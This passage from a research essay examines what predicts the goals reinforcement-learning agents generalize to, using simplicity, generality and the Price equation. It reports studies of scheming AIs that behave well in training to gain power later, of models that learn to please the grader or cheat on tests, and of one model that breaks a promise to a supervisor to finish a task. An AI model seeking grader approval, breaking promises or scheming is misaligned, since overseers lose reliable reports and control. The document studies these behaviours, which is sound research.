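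Minimising the worst-case regret, measured against the best policy for each corridor, gives rare corridors much more influence. An agent that always goes right has an average regret of only 0.009, but its highest regret is 0.9, however rarely the flag is on the left. A training method that searches for the corridors with the highest regret would therefore train the agent mostly on corridors that separate the two goals. This method can't help if the training set contains no such corridors, and it needs an estimate of the best possible return in each corridor.

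The reward also has to differ between the goals. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model whose goal is to please its grader, the process that scores its outputs, can earn a high reward in every training environment. Adding environments may then leave that goal uncorrected.

### Arguments from simplicity

When the reward can't distinguish between two goals, which one the agent learns depends on the learner. A common argument is that training favours goals with short descriptions. One clear advantage of short rules is that they stay short as the environment grows. "Find the exit" describes good behaviour in a maze of any size, while a list of correct moves gets longer with the maze. But "always go right" is just as short, and it is hardly a goal, since an agent that follows it does nothing to get around an obstacle. A preference for short descriptions could explain why agents learn rules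 instead of lists, but not which rule they learn.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines a version of this argument about schemers, which are AI systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. Many different goals could motivate such behaviour, so training could choose a very simple one. Carlsmith finds discussions of the topic vague about what "simple" means, and separates two measures:

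- re-writing simplicity: how short a program would be if someone rewrote the network's algorithm in a language such as Python;
- parameter simplicity: how few of its own parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm.

The first of these has the same problem of choosing a language. Parameter simplicity avoids that problem and concerns a resource that training has to allocate, but nobody has settled how to measure it. Carlsmith also warns against calling a goal simple just because training is likely to produce it, since that would make the argument that training favors simple goals true by definition.

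In the corridor, the two measures can give very different margins. If the program receives the positions as numbers, "reach the flag" is only a few symbols longer than "go right". If the network receives images, finding the flag may take thousands of parameters, while going right takes almost none. The margin shrinks if the network already detects flags for another purpose.

Training might favour simplicity because a simpler algorithm uses fewer parameters, which leaves more of them for other work that earns reward. Carlsmith finds this reason the most convincing. There is also some evidence that networks with random parameters tend to compute simple functions even before training.

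Carlsmith then estimates how many parameters a simpler goal would save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. Even this overstates the saving, because a capable model needs the concept of honesty to understand the world, whatever its goal is. The model only needs extra parameters to point to the concept as the thing to pursue. With 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, a pointer needs no more than 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of the model.

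Whether 50 bits is a small difference depends on how simplicity affects training. If training favors simple goals because they use fewer parameters, saving 50 out of a trillion can hardly matter. But if each extra bit halves the probability that training arrives at a goal, 50 extra bits make the goal about 10¹⁵ times less likely. Carlsmith doesn't assume this halving, and his conclusion that the differences are small would not hold if he did.

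A strong preference for simplicity might also give a model trained to collect gold coins the goal of getting as much hydrogen as possible, if hydrogen were the easiest concept to point to. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions and notes that most accounts of scheming involve goals with some connection to training. The goal of running right in CoinRun had such a connection, since running right was part of what had earned the reward.

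### Smooth, fast and familiar goals

Carlsmith suggests that training would sooner fit a straight line than a complicated curve to dots that lie roughly along a line. This could reflect a bias toward smooth functions rather than functions with short programs, and the two don't always coincide. A gentle curve through a thousand arbitrary heights is smooth, but describing it requires listing all the heights. One line of code can check whether an even number of lights is on, but that function isn't smooth, because switching any single light changes the answer.

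Speed of computation is another possible criterion. "Go right" needs no calculation, while "reach the flag" may require searching for a route if there are walls. In CoinRun, running right is plausibly the shorter, smoother and faster rule, so the result supports all three preferences equally.

The ranking of goals also depends on what the network has already learned. In an experiment reported in The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better*, Chloe Li's team in the Anthropic Fellows Program trained two copies of a model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese but not Brie de Meaux. The first copy's documents attributed the preferences to pro-American values, and the second's attributed them to affordability. The team then fine-tuned both copies on the same statements of these preferences. Afterward, the first copy took more pro-American positions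 on policy, while the second came to prefer accessible products in areas such as art and fashion.

Since the fine-tuning data were identical, no measure computed from those data alone could have predicted the difference. Besides supplying a concept, the documents presented the value as the reason for the preferences, and the team found that mentioning values and behaviour together was not enough without this explanation. The experiment therefore shows that earlier training can determine which goal a model generalizes to, but not that it does so by shortening the goal's description. The experiment also used examples of behaviour instead of reinforcement learning.

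### Pleasing the grader

For a language model, "do what the grader rewards" is a candidate goal in every training environment. Højmark and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They measure this by changing the beliefs:

1. They generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader prefers one coding style and another authority prefers the opposite. For example, the grader may like double quotes while users like single quotes.
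2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies coding tasks and compare how often each uses double quotes.

The result is a gap in log-odds:

gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers the style) − logit(rate when the other authority does)

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents have to set two authorities against each other because, in early tests with only one, models assumed that everyone else wanted the same thing.

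To check the method, the team trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

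The team then applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, all from one training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader over users, leadership and EU law grew in each case during the run. The gaps between pairs of other authorities changed little.

Another test was about honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so. In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The last column shows the result of the formula above.

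| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating on tests had a similar effect. An open model that Redwood Research had trained this way shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Another open model shifted by 15 points, up from 2.

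Description length in a fixed language doesn't easily explain these results, because the length of "do what the grader rewards" stays the same throughout training. Complexity measured relative to the network could change if the model's concept of a grader became easier to use during training. However, Højmark and colleagues did not measure the complexity of any goal, and other things changed between the checkpoints. They considered several alternative explanations, including that later checkpoints absorb the documents better, and found that none adequately accounted for the trend.

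The trend comes from a single run and may not generalize. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have worked as well on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get reliable results, and they say that a null result on a new model would be ambiguous.

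An Anthropic study suggests that a model's learned goal can depend on signs that its output will be graded. In the study, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, and it learned to cheat. It was no worse than ordinary Claude on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking or grading, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to misbehave on such tests by adding a prompt about grading and making a grader clearly visible.

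The result is weak evidence for or against a preference for short goals, because one can reconcile it with that preference after the fact. "Cheat if there is a grader" has a condition that "cheat" lacks, so if training chose the shorter rule, the model should have cheated everywhere. But "get a high grade" describes the same behaviour as the conditional rule without needing a condition, and it is short in any language that treats grades as a basic concept.

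### How training spreads a trait

Another approach is to ask which tendencies training makes more common, rather than which goal is simplest. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait spread, and verifies it on several models and kinds of training. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

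A separate paper shows how the accounting for a trait can work. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, for the training of language models. Let s be the amount of a trait in an answer, and let ω be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Then

change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

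The covariance is positive if training makes answers with the trait more likely. The other term measures changes in the trait score of a given answer, and is zero if the trait depends only on the answer.

For example, suppose half of a model's answers follow a hint in the question. Of the answers that follow the hint, 75% are right, compared with 25% of those that don't. An update multiplies the probability of each right answer by 1.2 and each wrong answer by 0.8. The average ω is then 1.1 for answers that follow the hint and 0.9 for the rest. The share of answers that follow the hint rises from 50% to 55%, and the covariance is 0.05, even though the reward depends only on whether an answer is right.

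Soubki and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a model with half a billion parameters. It answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that each included a suggested answer, and it received a reward only for correct answers. Across different runs, the suggestion was right in 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the training questions. After training, the researchers gave the models wrong suggestions. Models from the runs with 50% or more followed almost all of them, while models from the 10% and 25% runs ignored them, as did models trained without suggestions. The researchers also used the Price equation to calculate how much training changed the models' tendency to follow suggestions. The results were within 0.033 of the measured changes, on a scale where 1 means that the model always follows the suggestion.

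In the 50% runs, following the suggestion earned only half of the available reward. The reward therefore distinguished "follow the suggestion" from "find the right answer", but the worse strategy still became more common, probably because copying a letter was much easier for such a small model than doing the sum. Training can thus produce a goal that is easy to learn even when that goal doesn't fit the training reward perfectly.

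The Price equation doesn't forecast such outcomes, as Soubki and colleagues acknowledge, because calculating ω requires the probabilities after the update. In the original training corridor, heading for the flag and going right are the same trait, so they have the same covariance with ω. The two differ only when the flag is elsewhere, where ω depends on how the network generalizes, which is what we wanted to predict.

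A feature's correlation with reward at the start of training is more useful for forecasting, though it does not measure how complex the feature is. Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a larger model while it trained on school maths problems. Features that correlated positively with reward at the start generally became stronger, and those that correlated negatively became weaker, mostly within the first five updates.

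### Generality and shortness

*Physics of RL*, a blog post, uses a toy model to explain why varied training might favour reward-seeking. In each environment, the agent can either reason about reward or rely on a local habit. What happens depends on three quantities:

- the skill gap: how much more reward one approach earns than the other;
- learnability: how quickly each approach improves with practice;
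- transfer: how much practice in one environment helps in another.

Suppose training has 1,000 steps, divided equally between the environments. A local habit benefits only from steps in its own environment, while a general strategy also gets half the benefit of each step in the other environments through transfer.

| Number of environments | Effective practice for each local habit | Effective practice for the general strategy in each environment |
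|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 550 |
| 100 | 10 | 505 |

With 100 environments, the general strategy gets about 50 times as much practice as any local habit. The habits might catch up if training were unlimited, so the amount of compute matters.

In the simulations in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking increased with the variety of environments if it earned more reward on average than local habits and transferred at least as well. The post describes its assumptions as partly unrealistic. One is that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help an agent that does think about it.

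Reward-seeking also needs more environments to dominate when its starting probability is lower, and the relationship is roughly linear on a log-log plot. If each extra bit in a strategy's description halves its starting probability, each bit multiplies the number of environments needed by a constant factor. Under that assumption, a strategy with a long description starts at a disadvantage, but generality can make up for it. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also studies how the starting model affects the outcome, including through "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

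A general strategy may also have a shorter description than the local habits it replaces. A commenter on *Physics of RL* argues that skills use resources, so a strategy that works everywhere should win because it gives the same performance with fewer. Suppose each local habit takes 20 bits to describe, while a general strategy takes 500 bits plus 5 for each environment. The habits are shorter in total for 10 environments, at 200 bits against 550. The general strategy is shorter from 34 environments on, and for 100 it takes 1,000 bits against 2,000.

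Something similar happens in the corridor example if training also includes vertical corridors with the flag always at the top. "Reach the flag" works in both kinds, while the competing rule becomes "go right in horizontal corridors and up in vertical ones". Each new kind of corridor makes the competing rule longer, even though both rules still earn the same reward.

Generality therefore seems a better predictor than the length of a single goal when a broad strategy competes with many narrow ones, but it helps much less in choosing between broad strategies. Another comment on the post points out that arithmetic also generalizes well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The goal that developers usually want is also general and separate from seeking reward, since doing what the user or developer intends is useful in nearly every environment. Whether a model learns this goal or learns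 to please the grader may depend more on how often the two conflict during training, and on which one the grader then rewards.

### What a test would have to vary

To test whether complexity predicts goal generalization, an experiment needs at least two goals that earn the same reward in training and lead to different behaviour afterwards. The experimenters would have to measure the complexity of each goal before training, for example by how much data the network needs to learn the relevant concept. They would then have to vary three things separately:

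- the complexity of each goal for the network, by changing what it learns beforehand;
- the number of environments in which each goal works, with the total amount of training fixed;
- how often the untrained agent already behaves as each goal requires.

The closest existing test is Marty and colleagues' work on handwritten digits, but their networks learned from labels and had no goals. The cheese experiment varied what a model had learned beforehand but didn't measure complexity. Soubki and colleagues varied how often a shortcut worked, and Højmark and colleagues compared stages of a training run in which skill, knowledge and the amount of training changed together. None of these experiments used the measured complexity of candidate goals to predict which one a reinforcement-learning agent would pursue.

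The corridor with a flag would be an easy place to start. First training the network to detect flags would make "reach the flag" simpler for it without changing the number of corridors in which that goal works. Adding vertical corridors would make the goal more general, but it would also lengthen the competing rule, so the experimenters would have to measure both effects.
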